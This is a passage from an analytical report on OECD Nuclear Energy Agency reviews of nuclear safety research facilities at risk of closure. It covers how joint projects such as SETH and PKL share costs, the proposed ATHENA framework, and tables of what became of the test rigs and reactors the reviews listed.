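Test reactors have a different problem, which is age. The 2007 NEA group found that all the relevant ones in Europe were 40 to 50 years old, and those in Japan, the United States and Canada were in much the same position. The exception was HANARO in South Korea, which had run for about ten years. Test reactors are also the most expensive facilities to replace, and even running one can cost too much for a joint project. The group ruled out a joint project at PHEBUS, the French reactor used for severe-accident tests, because the experiments cost so much and took so long to prepare. It left the French authorities to organise a programme there, and PHEBUS later closed.

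The 2021 group concluded that old or specialised reactors need substantial support from their own governments. It hoped that new reactors, including the American Versatile Test Reactor, would fill some of the gaps. The Versatile Test Reactor, which the group thought could be ready by 2026, was to supply the fast neutrons needed to test fuel and materials for some advanced designs. In 2025 the NEA roadmap reported that the agency's member countries still lacked a fast-neutron test reactor.

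### National decisions and the loss of teams

When the 2021 NEA group reviewed the facilities named in 2007, it attributed seven closures to national decisions. This label identifies who decided but not why, and the reason for a "national decision" may well be a budget cut or a large repair bill.

The group explained more fully why RD-14M, a Canadian thermal-hydraulic rig for heavy-water reactors, closed. Its owner decommissioned it in 2019 after consulting industry and the regulator, who found no open safety issue that justified keeping it. The group saw an earlier stage of the same process in South Korea, where research on heavy-water reactors was declining while work on other advanced designs continued, so it added a Korean moderator-cooling rig to the facilities that the CSNI should watch.

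A team can also break up while its rig is still standing. TROI, another Korean facility, is one of the few where researchers can drop large amounts of real molten-core material, up to 20 kilograms, into water. By 2021 nobody had used it for NEA projects for a few years, although there was no immediate plan to dismantle it. In the 2001 review's terms, the capability may have been at risk even though the facility was not.

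Skills of this kind take a long time to rebuild. The 2001 NEA group reported that Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom had already lost facilities and capabilities for studying radioactive iodine and other fission products. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency statement, the people who held most of the knowledge would retire over the next few years. Their departure also put old results at risk, because nobody was paying to keep the data and documentation in a form modern software could use.

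The NEA runs a training scheme that places students and young professionals with experts at host organisations. Magwood (2026), in *Developing the Workforce of Tomorrow*, counted more than 235 completed fellowships since the scheme began in 2019. They last one to twelve months, so they can draw people into the field but not replace a team with decades of practice. The scheme also relies on working facilities such as PANDA, where one completed project was based, so every closure leaves newcomers fewer places to learn to run an experiment.

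### Two labels on different scales

The reviews use two labels for risk. A facility is **at short-term risk** if it is likely to shut within a stated period unless someone acts. A facility is **to be monitored** if it is critical and hard to replace, and the CSNI should track it over a longer period. Each review uses its own time horizons.

| Review | At short-term risk | To be monitored | Short-term window when the report came out |
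|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Closure likely within one to two years | Mostly a longer-term action, beyond five years | Nearly over, if counted from December 1999, when the group froze its text |
| 2007 | One to two years, meaning 2006–2007 | Beyond 2007 | In its last year |
| 2021 | One to three years: 2019–21 in one place, 2021–24 in another | More than three years | In its last year or its first, depending on which dates apply |

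The first label describes danger and the second mainly describes importance, so they do not form a single scale. The 2007 NEA group put six facilities on both lists. For four of them, including PANDA and QUENCH, it noted that long-term monitoring depended on someone first acting to save them. A facility labeled "to be monitored" may therefore already be at risk of closure.

The reviews give no probability for either label and no schedule for checking monitored facilities. The risk assessments also depend heavily on what host countries are willing to disclose about their plans. The 2021 NEA group left some facilities off its list because member countries no longer identified them as being at risk.

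The 2021 review gives two sets of dates for the same facilities, 2019–21 in the heading of the main table and 2021–24 in the executive summary. Most likely, the group compiled the table in about 2019 and revised the summary later. Other differences between the summary and the concluding chapter also suggest this. The summary describes ESTER, a new project at two French facilities, as already under way, but the chapter says the proposal is still in preparation. The summary says Japan was expected to propose a new project at its ROSA facility, while the chapter describes the situation as unclear because Japan had yet to decide whether to keep supporting the facility. If a rig had at most three years left in 2019, the later dates in the summary overstate how long it had.

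Forecasts can also be too gloomy. The 2001 NEA group expected Canada's NRU test reactor to shut by 2005, but it ran until 2018.

### How quickly a snapshot ages

The NEA group froze its text in December 1999 and published it in 2001 with only a few updates. By then, the situation of three of the facilities it had been considering had changed.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had announced the closure of the first, FARO. This left MAGICO and Japan's ALPHA as the main places for studying how melt reacts with water, and then ALPHA came under threat too. The group admitted that "events have overtaken the Senior Group". It had recommended a specialist meeting to decide what research was still needed and how to protect the remaining facilities, and the CSNI had approved this. By the time the report was final, experts had met to discuss the behaviour of core debris, but the meeting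 on melt and water was still under consideration.

The group removed BETHSY, a French thermal-hydraulic rig, from its original list of threatened facilities because the rig would no longer be available. A list of facilities at risk can therefore get shorter because facilities have closed, so its length is a poor measure of whether the situation is improving.

The 2001 group had asked only for monitoring of Japan's ROSA facility, but the 2007 NEA group recorded that the facility later came close to shutting down and that the CSNI organised a project there. The 2007 report lists PKL as being in near-term danger in one table and as not being in near-term danger in another.

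The 2001 group concluded from the loss of FARO that the CSNI had to monitor the situation continuously and respond to events. Full reviews came six and then fourteen years apart, which was too infrequent to do this alone. The committee also acted between reviews, as it did for ROSA, and NEA groups published narrower surveys, such as one in 2004 on whether large earthquake-testing facilities were at risk. This monitoring covered some fields more than others, and outsiders had no regular public record to consult.

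The longer gap between reviews mattered most for test reactors. The 2007 group put Halden, NRU and Japan's JMTR on its monitoring list and reported no near-term concerns about facilities for testing materials. All three reactors shut down before the next review, when they could have been moved to the more urgent list.

More frequent reviews might not have saved these facilities. The 2001 group learned of FARO's closure as it happened and could offer only a meeting. Early warning is most useful when somebody has the money and authority to act on it. For an ageing reactor, that is usually the host government, which already knows about the problem. A warning still helps other countries, which can run urgent tests, copy the data or book time elsewhere before the reactor shuts. For this purpose, a short list of facilities and their funding end dates, updated every year, would probably have been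 more useful than a thorough review every decade or so.

### Facilities that stay open but out of reach

Both labels are about closure, but researchers can also lose access to a facility that keeps running. The monitoring list in the 2021 NEA review includes two Russian installations, the MIR test reactor and PSB-VVER, a thermal-hydraulic rig for the VVER. The VVER is a Russian-designed type of pressurised water reactor that also operates in the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia. The group counted MIR among the reactors that could take over some of the work of Halden and NRU, and reported plans for a project at MIR within a new NEA irradiation programme.

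Russia's NEA membership was suspended soon afterwards, at some point between the 2021 review, which lists Russia as an ordinary member, and the 2025 NEA roadmap, which marks it as suspended. Neither membership list gives an exact date or explains what the suspension means for experiments. A slide that Magwood presented in January 2026 still showed one member as suspended.

The effect on access is not obvious, because membership had never been a condition for working with Russian facilities. Russia was not a member in 2007, when the NEA group first put MIR and PSB-VVER on its monitoring list, and the agency has completed a joint project at PSB-VVER. Political interest in working together made this possible. The 2001 NEA group had argued that projects in Russia would help preserve important facilities there and support Western efforts to improve nuclear safety in the former Soviet Union.

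A new joint project at either facility looks unlikely while Russia is suspended, even if both remain in good working order. Neither label would show this change, so a reviewer would need a separate entry for access, stating who can use the facility, on what terms, and where they could go instead.

For VVER thermal-hydraulics, the alternative on the 2021 list is PACTEL in Finland. The 2007 group's target was at least one thermal-hydraulic facility per reactor type worldwide, but PSB-VVER could meet that target on its own even if most of the countries that need it could not use it. The 2001 group was more cautious and warned member countries not to rely on the survival of key facilities elsewhere.

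## How joint projects and shared frameworks pay for a facility

When a review group wants to save a facility, it usually recommends a joint project, in which the owner runs a test programme for a few years and several countries share the cost and the results. The NEA was organising such projects long before its first review. In June 1958, its first year, it agreed with Norway's atomic energy institute to jointly operate an experimental reactor at Halden.

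According to the NEA's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012), countries first cooperated on large research programmes that national industries later took over. By the early 1980s, countries were struggling to continue even their own safety research without outside support. In 1983, at the United States' suggestion, ten countries started the first joint project devoted entirely to safety, at the LOFT reactor.

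Most projects since then have paid for more experiments on a rig that one country had already built for its own purposes. German engineers built PKL to compare ways of injecting emergency cooling water, and the Swiss built PANDA to test passive components for advanced boiling-water reactors. By 2026, countries had completed nearly 60 joint projects on nuclear safety through the NEA.

### From a proposal to shared data

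The organisation that operates the facility normally starts the process, because it wants partners to share the cost of its next programme. Its country submits an initial proposal to the CSNI. If the committee endorses it, experts from interested countries meet to comment on the planned tests, which also gives an early impression of who might join. A specialist working group then reviews the proposal, and the CSNI can ask for a second review by the group that oversees its whole programme. NEA staff draft an agreement, the operator supplies a detailed technical annex, and the NEA formally asks member countries whether they want to take part. The NEA set out this procedure in its 2002 guidelines.

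Countries and companies have to judge whether the tests would help answer their own questions. The operator must convince them that they share the problem and that its rig is the best place to study it. The NEA encourages participants to change the proposed programme and add to it, so the operator can't simply offer a finished one. Some projects leave one or two tests open until the end so participants can choose them based on earlier results. According to LUT University's *SYStem THERmal hydraulics (SYSTHER)*, a current project on reactor cooling also includes open tests.

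The host country typically pays 50% of the programme's actual cost, and the other participants divide the rest. The agreement limits how much each participant pays and for how long, which probably makes it easier for research managers to get approval at home.

Once the project starts, the operator runs the tests, but the participants share responsibility for the outcome. Their representatives sit on a management board, which can change the programme and reallocate money. A technical group advises the board and tells the operator how to present results so that the participating countries can use them. The NEA provides administrative and technical support.

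Participants also do a lot of work away from the rig. Analysts in several countries try to predict a test with their own computer codes, then compare their predictions with the measurements and with one another. This can keep analysts in practice in countries without a large rig. The operator has no formal duty to interpret the results, but the NEA recommends that it offer at least a first interpretation.

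Only the participants receive the data at first. Under a general OECD rule, the results become available to all member countries no later than three years after the project ends.

The experimental projects that began between 1983 and 2011, excluding the much larger programmes at Halden, LOFT and CABRI, lasted about four years and cost about EUR 4 million on average. Costs ranged from about EUR 1 million to about EUR 9 million. An average project had 15 participating organisations, of which seven were safety organisations, six were research organisations and two were companies. Some projects had no companies. Projects that only collect information cost far less. In 2011, for example, eleven countries began pooling their records of damaged pipes and other metal components for EUR 120,000 a year.

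Even the larger sums are modest compared with the cost of maintaining a large test facility. SYSTHER has a budget of about EUR 5 million for 2025 to 2028. Its three operators, Framatome in Germany, LUT University in Finland and the French atomic energy commission CEA, are using five facilities, according to the NEA's *Strengthening thermal-hydraulics research in nuclear safety*. The budget averages about EUR 250,000 per facility per year, whereas the 2007 review group set its threshold for an expensive facility at US$1 million a year in running costs.

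A joint project therefore pays mainly for tests. The income may persuade an owner to keep a rig and its team, but the owner must still pay for the building, maintenance and permanent staff. If a project's budget covers only part of these costs, the host's real share is more than half.

### The SETH project

The SETH project shows how the procedure worked for facilities that were about to close. The 2001 review group wanted to maintain three thermal-hydraulic rigs at risk of closing in the near term: PANDA in Switzerland, PKL in Germany and SPES in Italy. The CSNI called for an international thermal-hydraulics project in December 1999, before the group's report appeared, according to the NEA's *Final Report of the PKL Experimental Program Within the OECD/SETH Project*. The companies operating the rigs proposed programmes, schedules and costs, and worked with NEA staff to combine them into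 a single proposal. Member countries received it in mid-2000, and the project started in April 2001. SETH stands for SESAR Thermal-Hydraulics, after the expert group.

The proposal included only PANDA and PKL. The 2012 NEA report states that SPES had no host-country support but does not explain why. Italy had shut its last nuclear power plants by 1990, so its government may have seen little reason to pay for a large reactor safety rig. Italy still joined SETH, which gave it access to results from the German and Swiss rigs, presumably for much less than hosting a rig would have cost.

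Fifteen countries took part in the first phase, which ran from 2001 to 2006 and cost US$4.7 million, according to the NEA's *SESAR Thermal-Hydraulics (SETH) Project*. They included the two hosts, large nuclear countries such as the United States, France and Japan, and Turkey, which had no nuclear power plant.

The two rigs tested different parts of a reactor. At PKL, researchers tested countermeasures for two types of accident in the cooling system of a pressurised water reactor. At PANDA, they studied how gases, mainly simulated hydrogen, spread through a containment. PANDA's large connected vessels let them study gas flows in three dimensions, so the results could help validate the detailed fluid simulations then coming into use. The Swiss had originally built PANDA for a different purpose. Combining cooling-system and containment tests may have made the project appeal to more countries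 than either rig would have alone.

The second phase, SETH-2, ran from 2007 to 2010 with nine countries and a budget of US$3.2 million. It used PANDA again and MISTRA in France, while PKL had its own joint project. At PANDA, researchers released jets of gas vertically and horizontally, and tested sprays, coolers and recombiners (devices that remove hydrogen by combining it with oxygen). At MISTRA, they let the gases settle into layers, then observed how steam jets, sprays and wall condensation affected the layers. Because the vessels differed in size and shape, the researchers could compare similar tests to see whether scale changed the result.

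Countries found this attractive because most of them paid far less than it would have cost to build a rig. If the two hosts together paid half of the first phase, the other thirteen countries paid an average of about US$180,000 each for the whole period. On the same assumption, the seven countries that joined the hosts in SETH-2 paid about US$230,000 each. These are rough estimates, and the actual shares may have been different.

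SETH started 16 months after the CSNI's recommendation, which was fairly quick for an agreement among fifteen countries. But a wait that long could use up most of the one to two years' warning implied by the 2001 group's short-term label, and an owner whose money ran out sooner would have needed other support while the countries negotiated.

### Why countries share the cost, and why some may stay out

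In an invented example, a four-year test programme costs EUR 4 million. The results are worth EUR 2.5 million to the host country, which also keeps an experienced team, and EUR 0.6 million to each of nine other countries. The programme is therefore worth EUR 7.9 million to the ten countries together, nearly twice its cost. But none would pay for it alone, since even the host would lose EUR 1.5 million.

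If the host pays half, it gains EUR 0.5 million after costs. The other countries divide the remaining EUR 2 million, so the benefit to each depends on how many join.

| Other countries that join | Payment by each (EUR million) | Gain to each after payment (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.07 |

If only three countries join, each pays more than the results are worth to it, and the project fails. An operator therefore has good reason to find out how many countries are interested before committing to a programme.

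The project can also fail because of the host. If the results were worth only EUR 1.5 million to the host, it would refuse to pay EUR 2 million, even though the project would still be worth EUR 6.9 million to the ten countries together. The nine partners could instead pay EUR 3 million between them. Each would then pay EUR 0.33 million for results worth EUR 0.6 million, and the host would pay EUR 1 million for results worth EUR 1.5 million. A strict rule that the host pays half would prevent this agreement.

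SPES may have been such a case, though nobody published what its results would have been worth to each country. There is also a good argument for requiring a large contribution from the host, which keeps the equipment, jobs and skills after the project ends. If the host won't pay much for them, its partners may doubt that it will keep the facility open long enough to finish the tests.

Free-riding is another danger. If the operator published all the data immediately, a country could stay out, save EUR 0.22 million and still receive results worth EUR 0.6 million. Every partner has the same incentive, and each one that leaves raises the cost for the others. The project could collapse even though all ten countries want the results.

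Exclusive access to the data reduces this temptation. A country outside a four-year project may wait up to seven years for the results of the first test, since they can be released as late as three years after the project ends. In the example, joining is worth the price of EUR 0.22 million if the delay would reduce the value of the results by at least that much. Participants can also influence the choice of tests and question the experimenters directly, which a country that waits for the data can't do.

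This solution has drawbacks. According to the 2012 NEA report, joint projects suit medium- and long-term questions because they take years to organise and complete. But these are also the questions on which a country can most easily wait. The delay in releasing results also keeps safety information from some regulators. The same report argues that all NEA member countries need the results to agree on a safety issue. Participants in several projects have released selected data early so that a wider group could test its codes against them. Early release is good for safety, but it makes joining a project slightly less valuable.

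Exclusive data also can't make countries pay to keep a rig available in case unexpected questions arise. Every country with similar reactors benefits from that availability, even those that have never joined a project there. They can wait until a question arises and join then, provided someone else has kept the rig running. Joint projects therefore pay for answers to known questions better than they pay for keeping a rig available between projects.

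### Centres of excellence

The 2001 review group also proposed centres of excellence to preserve expertise as well as rigs. In its statement that year, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency committee adopted the group's definition, which allows two forms or a combination of them. In the first, countries agree that a recognised team and its major facility are an international resource, and support them jointly for a reasonable period. In the second, countries use a recognised research programme on a major topic to maintain their own capability in that field.

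The first form resembles a long joint project, but the second needs no single large rig. The second suited research on radioactive iodine and other fission products, which depends heavily on experienced specialists. A joint project pays for a list of tests and then ends, but a centre was supposed to give specialists a reason to stay in the field between projects.

The committee recommended considering such centres immediately, but expected practical difficulties with continuity of funding, the movement of researchers between countries, the recognition of academic qualifications, and the security of national strategic needs. It thought that no country should have to give up a facility or capability and rely only on a centre elsewhere. This limits the savings, because a country that keeps its own capability has to pay for that as well as for the centre. But it also lets laboratories in different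 countries check one another's results. Some members wanted centres in every major region of the OECD for this reason, and because research programmes attract and train new experts.

The proposal for a centre on iodine led to an ordinary joint project, the Behaviour of Iodine Project, which ran from 2007 to 2011. Researchers measured how readily iodine sticks to surfaces inside a containment and leaves them again at different temperatures and humidities. They also studied how reactions on these surfaces turn iodine into a gas, which is harder to contain. Canada's AECL contributed the results of three experiments from its radioiodine test facility. A second project, from 2011 to 2014, studied how iodine interacts with paint and forms organic compounds.

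Researchers on the THAI project in Germany also studied iodine, and the STEM project in France, which began in 2011, dealt more generally with the radioactive material that a damaged reactor might release. Together these projects kept specialists at work in several countries. The CSNI had accepted that a coordinated network of experts and facilities could count as a centre of excellence. But the projects each had an end date, so they did not provide the continuous funding a centre would have needed.

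The group's other early proposal, for a centre on molten fuel and water, led to something closer to the original idea. In a programme called SERENA, specialists first compared the computer codes that predict steam explosions. They concluded that an explosion inside the reactor vessel would not threaten the containment, but they could not rule out that one outside the vessel might. They then recommended experiments at KROTOS in France and TROI in South Korea, and a joint project at the two rigs began in 2008. The specialists had narrowed the question before countries paid for tests, but the large FARO rig had closed by then.

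### Projects that arrive one at a time

The main limit of joint projects is that they need a willing host. If a facility's country declines to pay a substantial share, there will be no project, however highly a review group rates the facility, because the CSNI won't act as host.

Joint projects are also usually too small to build a major facility or renovate an old reactor. Their budgets averaged about EUR 4 million, so most could only use what already existed. A partial exception was RASPLAV, a project on molten reactor cores at the Kurchatov Institute in Russia. Its first phase, from 1994 to 1996, was spent mainly on building up the experimental equipment and computer models that researchers used in the second.

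Because the operator usually proposes the project, the CSNI tends to consider proposals as they arrive. The 2021 review group warned against this. A country with a fixed research budget may join an early project and have nothing left for a more useful one a year later, or two projects may largely overlap. Some questions, like the four that the 2007 group found, also have no suitable facility, so no operator can propose a programme to study them.

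The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency committee was more confident in this approach in its 2008 statement, where it considered the way countries set up projects, and the continuous scrutiny by participants, an appropriate way to decide whether a facility was suitable or important enough to keep. This is reasonable, because a country that contributes money shows more clearly that it values a facility than an expert who rates it "High" or "Medium", and it can refuse to pay for a weak programme. But participants judge one proposal at a time according to their own needs, and nobody has to check whether the projects together cover the most important questions.

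The number of projects makes this harder. NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011) counted 17 under way in nuclear safety alone. In 2025, some countries belonged to all six thermal-hydraulic projects then running, and others to only one.

### The proposed frameworks

In 2023, the NEA held a Joint Projects Week where countries and organisations discussed the future of the system. According to the 2026 NEA plan, participants still considered joint projects effective and flexible, but wanted new arrangements to make the projects more attractive and better coordinated. In response, the agency proposed permanent frameworks in three fields: thermal-hydraulics, severe accidents, and the ageing of components and materials taken from working reactors. In December 2024, the CSNI decided that the NEA should set up frameworks in which countries could discuss the scope of proposed projects and how they fit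 together.

The 2025 NEA roadmap added recommendations on funding. It calls for public money and describes large collaborative platforms as essential for thermal-hydraulics. It proposes frameworks in which reactor designers, plant owners, regulators and laboratories would agree on the most important needs and jointly fund experiments and new infrastructure.

Sharing costs with industry raises the question of who should pay to show that a new reactor is safe. The 2008 OECD Nuclear Energy Agency statement called for a group to determine how much of the data on advanced designs should come from industry, and for regulators to consider how they could verify a company's findings independently. A shared experiment can serve both the regulator and the company, since each can analyse the same measurements separately. But if companies provide much of the money, regulators will need enough influence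 to make sure the tests cover the accidents they worry about.

The thermal-hydraulics framework is the most developed of the three. The NEA published a strategic plan for it, the Advanced Thermal-Hydraulic Experiment for Nuclear Analysis and Safety (ATHENA), in July 2026. Four of the plan's nine authors work for national regulators, three for the NEA, one for the reactor builder Framatome and one for South Korea's atomic energy research institute. They consider separate joint projects no longer sustainable, given the closure of major facilities and the loss of expertise. They cite FIDES-II, the comparable framework for test reactors, as evidence that a standing framework works better.

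#### Matching needs to facilities

ATHENA would coordinate joint projects rather than replace them. Members would decide together which experiments they need, arrange similar tests at different scales, compare computer codes, train young researchers, and look after the data. The framework would remain independent of the CSNI's programme but work closely with its experts.

The planners want to start from physical processes, such as natural circulation or condensation, because the same process can matter in several types of reactor. Members would list and rank the experiments they need on the core, cooling system, containment and new components. They would then compare this list with what existing facilities in NEA countries and beyond can do. If no facility could do the work, they could adapt one, combine several or encourage investment in a new one.

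One candidate is NIST-2, a rig at Oregon State University that supported the application for design approval of NuScale's small modular reactor. It has been on standby since 2023, and the planners think a joint project could bring it back into use for research on other small reactors. They also mention a new South Korean rig for small reactors, which could open to international projects after its first tests. Reviewers who look only for facilities in danger can easily miss these opportunities.

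The 2007 group also began with needs, but ATHENA's members would choose and fund experiments as well. ATHENA's planners accept that ranking gaps in knowledge can still be complex and subjective. Like the 2007 group, they turn to numerical importance scores, which they suggest could make the choices more transparent.

ATHENA's planners also want more than the 2007 group's minimum of one thermal-hydraulic facility per reactor type. They call for overlapping or complementary facilities, so that researchers have an alternative when one is unavailable and can compare results at different scales. The additional facilities would need funding.

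#### Money and members

The plan starts from money that countries already spend. In 2025, the NEA had seven thermal-hydraulic projects running or planned, with a total budget of about EUR 27.5 million. The planners put the combined annual budget at about EUR 6.25 million and suggest this as ATHENA's initial funding. Eighteen countries took part in these projects, including China, which is not an NEA member.

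The planners suggest starting two or three new projects a year, which would spread spending more evenly and let members respond sooner to new questions. This would probably take more money than they have. The seven projects cost an average of about EUR 3.9 million, so starting two a year would require nearly EUR 8 million annually, and starting three would require nearly EUR 12 million. At four years per project, eight to twelve would be running at once, whereas the plan's target for 2030 is six to eight. The planners want to increase the budget by attracting more members but have not set a target for how many.

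ATHENA would also leave the basic cost of a facility with its owner. Its planners write that maintaining facilities is not the framework's main mission, and that national governments and institutions must make sure suitable ones exist. ATHENA could help pay for experiments and for some new instruments or test sections. It could also encourage owners to invest by giving them a long-term research plan. But an owner who expects a project in three years still needs money to keep the team until then.

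The NEA has left the hardest decisions for 2026 and 2027, including how to govern and fund the framework, rank needs, and select facilities and projects. Much depends on whether members will pay into a common fund or choose which projects to support. A common fund would let ATHENA fund a rig between projects, but countries would sometimes pay for tests they don't need. Choosing project by project would let countries control their money, but they would still have an incentive to let others pay for spare capacity.

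ATHENA does not yet appear to have any members. The NEA was still establishing it in December 2025, according to *ETHC Newsletter 5* (2025) from SNETP, a European nuclear research network, and was still presenting it as a proposal in August 2026. The 18 countries in the existing projects are the obvious candidates, but taking part in those projects does not commit them to joining.

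## What happened to the facilities the reviews listed

Most of the test rigs that the 2001 and 2007 groups listed were still open in 2021, but more than half of the test reactors had closed. The NEA treats the surviving rigs as evidence that its reviews work. The reviews probably helped keep some of them open, but several survived without an NEA project, and PKL closed in 2024 after more than twenty years of almost continuous international support.

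### The outcomes so far

The table covers 24 rigs and seven test reactors. Most of the labels, actions and 2021 outcomes come from the 2021 NEA review, which traced what had become of earlier recommendations. The 2026 outcomes come from the NEA plan for ATHENA and, for the reactors, from the 2025 NEA roadmap. "Unconfirmed" means that a facility was open in 2021 but that neither the plan nor the roadmap shows it in use since. The facility may still be open, especially if it is used for something other than thermal-hydraulics, the only field the ATHENA plan covers.

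| Facility | Label | Action taken | Status in 2021 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Test rigs* | | | | |
| PANDA, Switzerland | At short-term risk, 2001 and 2007 | SETH, SETH-2 and HYMERES projects | Running, at short-term risk | Running; PANDA-2 project, 2026–2030 |
| PKL, Germany | At short-term risk, 2001; to be monitored, 2007 | SETH, four PKL projects, ETHARINUS | Running, at short-term risk | Closed in 2024 |
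| SPES, Italy | At short-term risk, 2001 | None (no host support) | Not reported | Not reported |
| ROSA, Japan | To be monitored, 2001 and 2007 | Two ROSA projects | Running, at short-term risk | Named for counterpart tests |
| ATLAS, South Korea | To be monitored, 2007 | Series of ATLAS projects | Running | ATLAS-4 project, 2025–2028 |
| PACTEL, Finland | To be monitored, 2007 | Tests alongside PKL | Running | SYSTHER project, 2025–2028 |
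| PSB-VVER, Russia | To be monitored, 2007 | One joint project | Open | Unconfirmed |
| RD-14M, Canada | To be monitored, 2007 | None named | Closed in 2019 | Closed |
| APEX and PUMA, United States | At short-term risk, 2007 | None named | Running, no longer at risk | Unconfirmed |
| FARO, Italy | Under threat, 2001 | SERENA expert group | Closed | Closed |
| KROTOS, France | Under threat, 2001 | SERENA group, then project | To be monitored | Unconfirmed |
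| RASPLAV, Russia | At short-term risk, 2001 | MASCA project | Not reported | Not reported |
| MACE (later MCCI), United States | At short-term risk, 2001 | MCCI project | Work moving to a new rig | Unconfirmed |
| THAI, Germany | To be monitored, 2007 | THAI projects, then THEMIS | Running, at short-term risk | THEMIS-2 project, 2025–2029 |
| QUENCH, Germany | At short-term risk, 2007 | QUENCH-ATF project | Running, at short-term risk | Unconfirmed |
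| MISTRA, France | At short-term risk, 2007 | SETH-2 project | To be monitored | SYSTHER project, 2025–2028 |
| VULCANO, France | At short-term risk, 2007 | National and EU projects | Running, no longer at risk | Unconfirmed |
| VERDON and CHROMIA, France | To be monitored, 2007 | STEM (CHROMIA only), then ESTER | Running, at short-term risk | Unconfirmed |
| COMET, Germany | Listed in 2007 | None named | Closed | Closed |
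| CTF and LSCF, Canada | Listed in 2007 | None named | Closed | Closed |
| ARTIST, Switzerland | Listed in 2007 | None named | Closed | Closed |
| *Test reactors* | | | | |
| PHEBUS, France | At short-term risk, 2007 | Left to French authorities | Closed | Closed |
| Halden, Norway | To be monitored, 2007 | Joint project since 1958 | Closed in 2018 | Closed |
| NRU, Canada | To be monitored, 2007 | None named | Closed in 2018 | Closed |
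| JMTR, Japan | To be monitored, 2007 | None named | Closed | Closed |
| CABRI, France | To be monitored, 2007 | Joint project since 2000 | Open | Available in 2025 |
| NSRR, Japan | To be monitored, 2007 | None named | Available, not at risk | Available in 2025 |
| MIR, Russia | To be monitored, 2007 | Project planned | Open | Unconfirmed |

Some entries required a judgement. The 2021 group did not say which of the two labels COMET, ARTIST and the two Canadian rigs had in 2007. It gave PHEBUS both labels, in different tables. MACE counts as open here, although its operators at Argonne National Laboratory planned to reuse some of its components in a new rig. The table leaves out zero-power reactors, several of which have also closed since 2007.

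| Outcome | Test rigs (24) | Test reactors (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Open in 2021 | 16 | 3 |
| Closed by 2021 | 6 | 4 |
| Not reported in 2021 | 2 | 0 |
| In use, available or named for a project in 2025–2026 | 6 | 2 |
| Closed by 2026 | 7 | 4 |
| Unconfirmed or not reported in 2026 | 11 | 1 |

Of the facilities whose fate in 2021 is known, about a quarter of the rigs had closed, compared with four of the seven reactors. If the ten closures had fallen at random across the 29 facilities, four or more reactors would have closed about one time in six. The count is therefore weak evidence that reactors are harder to save, and the way each kind of facility is funded is better evidence.

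The 2026 column has so many gaps partly because a large group of projects ended at about the same time. The NEA's *Future Research for Accident Management Enhancement in operating and future reactors* (2024), an announcement of a workshop at Argonne, lists seven projects due to finish in 2024 and 2025. Four now have successors, at ATLAS, THAI, PANDA and the rigs in SYSTHER. The other three, QUENCH-ATF, ESTER and ROSAU (the project on Argonne's new rig), deal mainly with overheated fuel and molten cores. The NEA has proposed a separate framework on severe accidents for these subjects. The future of QUENCH, VERDON and CHROMIA may depend on how soon that framework has funding.

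### Why more rigs than reactors survived

A joint project can pay for a large part of a rig's running costs. The three PKL projects that ran between 2008 and 2020 had budgets of about EUR 1.1 million a year, and the 2007 group classed any facility that cost more than US$1 million a year to run as expensive. PKL may have cost much more than that, but the project budgets were at least of the same order as the group's threshold.

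Owners can also leave many rigs idle for a while. KROTOS sat idle but in working order for several years while the SERENA specialists decided which experiments they wanted. A test reactor is much harder to leave idle. It holds nuclear fuel, so its owner has to pay for licensed operators, cooling, inspections and security even when no one has booked an experiment.

Refurbishment makes the difference larger. Most of the test reactors were already old in 2007, and joint projects are far too small to rebuild one, so refurbishment usually depends on the host government.

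Partners can do little once the host has decided to close a facility, as happened at Halden. It had the oldest joint project, and member countries had committed to funding its experiments until 2020, but the reactor closed in 2018. The partnership has continued in another form. The 2025 NEA roadmap describes a Halden project on people, technology and organisations, in which researchers study subjects such as digital control systems and cybersecurity.

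CABRI is still open and also had a joint project, which began in 2000. NSRR stayed open although the 2021 review names no NEA project there. Among these seven reactors, then, having a joint project does not distinguish the ones that stayed open from the rest. The 2021 group attributed the closures of PHEBUS, Halden and NRU to national decisions. National decisions can also reopen reactors, as the United States did when it restarted TREAT, its pulse reactor for testing fuel.

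After these losses, the NEA launched FIDES, a framework in which members pay for irradiation experiments at several of the remaining reactors instead of trying to rescue a particular one. The 2021 group thought that CABRI, BR-2 in Belgium, LVR-15 in the Czech Republic, MIR, TREAT and a few others could take over some of the lost work, but it expected FIDES to reduce the shortage only somewhat. The group gave the mid-2020s as the planned start for France's Jules Horowitz Reactor and the mid-2030s for MYRRHA in Belgium, so even on schedule, the first new reactor would start several years after Halden and NRU had closed.

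### PKL after SETH

PKL gives the strongest reason to doubt that joint projects can keep a facility open indefinitely. The 2001 group considered it in urgent danger, and SETH paid for experiments there from 2001 to 2003. The NEA's *Primary Coolant Loop Test Facility (PKL) Project* lists four more projects from January 2004 to September 2020, with only short breaks between them. A fifth, ETHARINUS, began in October 2020.

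The projects did not closely follow the reviews' recommendations. In 2007 the group recommended no short-term action on PKL, but PKL-2 began in April 2008. Countries were evidently willing to pay for tests at PKL whether or not a review group thought it needed help to stay open, and 13 of them, including China, took part in PKL-4.

PKL-2 and PKL-4 each included eight experiments, some with several runs. Some continued the work on boron dilution. Others studied the opposite problem, in which water boils away after a large pipe break and leaves so much boron behind that it may come out of solution in the core. The experimenters also simulated a loss of cooling in a shut-down, partly drained reactor and the rupture of several steam-generator tubes at once. During PKL-4 they rebuilt the top of the model vessel to resemble that of the EPR, a large modern reactor.

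The projects' yearly budget, however, stayed at about EUR 1.1 million for twelve years while prices rose. The total budget increased from EUR 3.9 million for PKL-2 to EUR 4.58 million for PKL-3 and EUR 4.78 million for PKL-4, but each project was longer than the one before. If Germany paid the usual half, all the other countries together contributed little more than half a million euros a year. Some of the money may have gone to the smaller rigs in Hungary, Finland and Germany where researchers ran complementary tests.

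Framatome, which owned PKL, also had to keep the team together between projects. The break before PKL-2 lasted almost a year and the one before PKL-3 about six months, but the later breaks were much shorter. On this evidence, PKL's international funding was more continuous in its last decade than in the years just after its first rescue.

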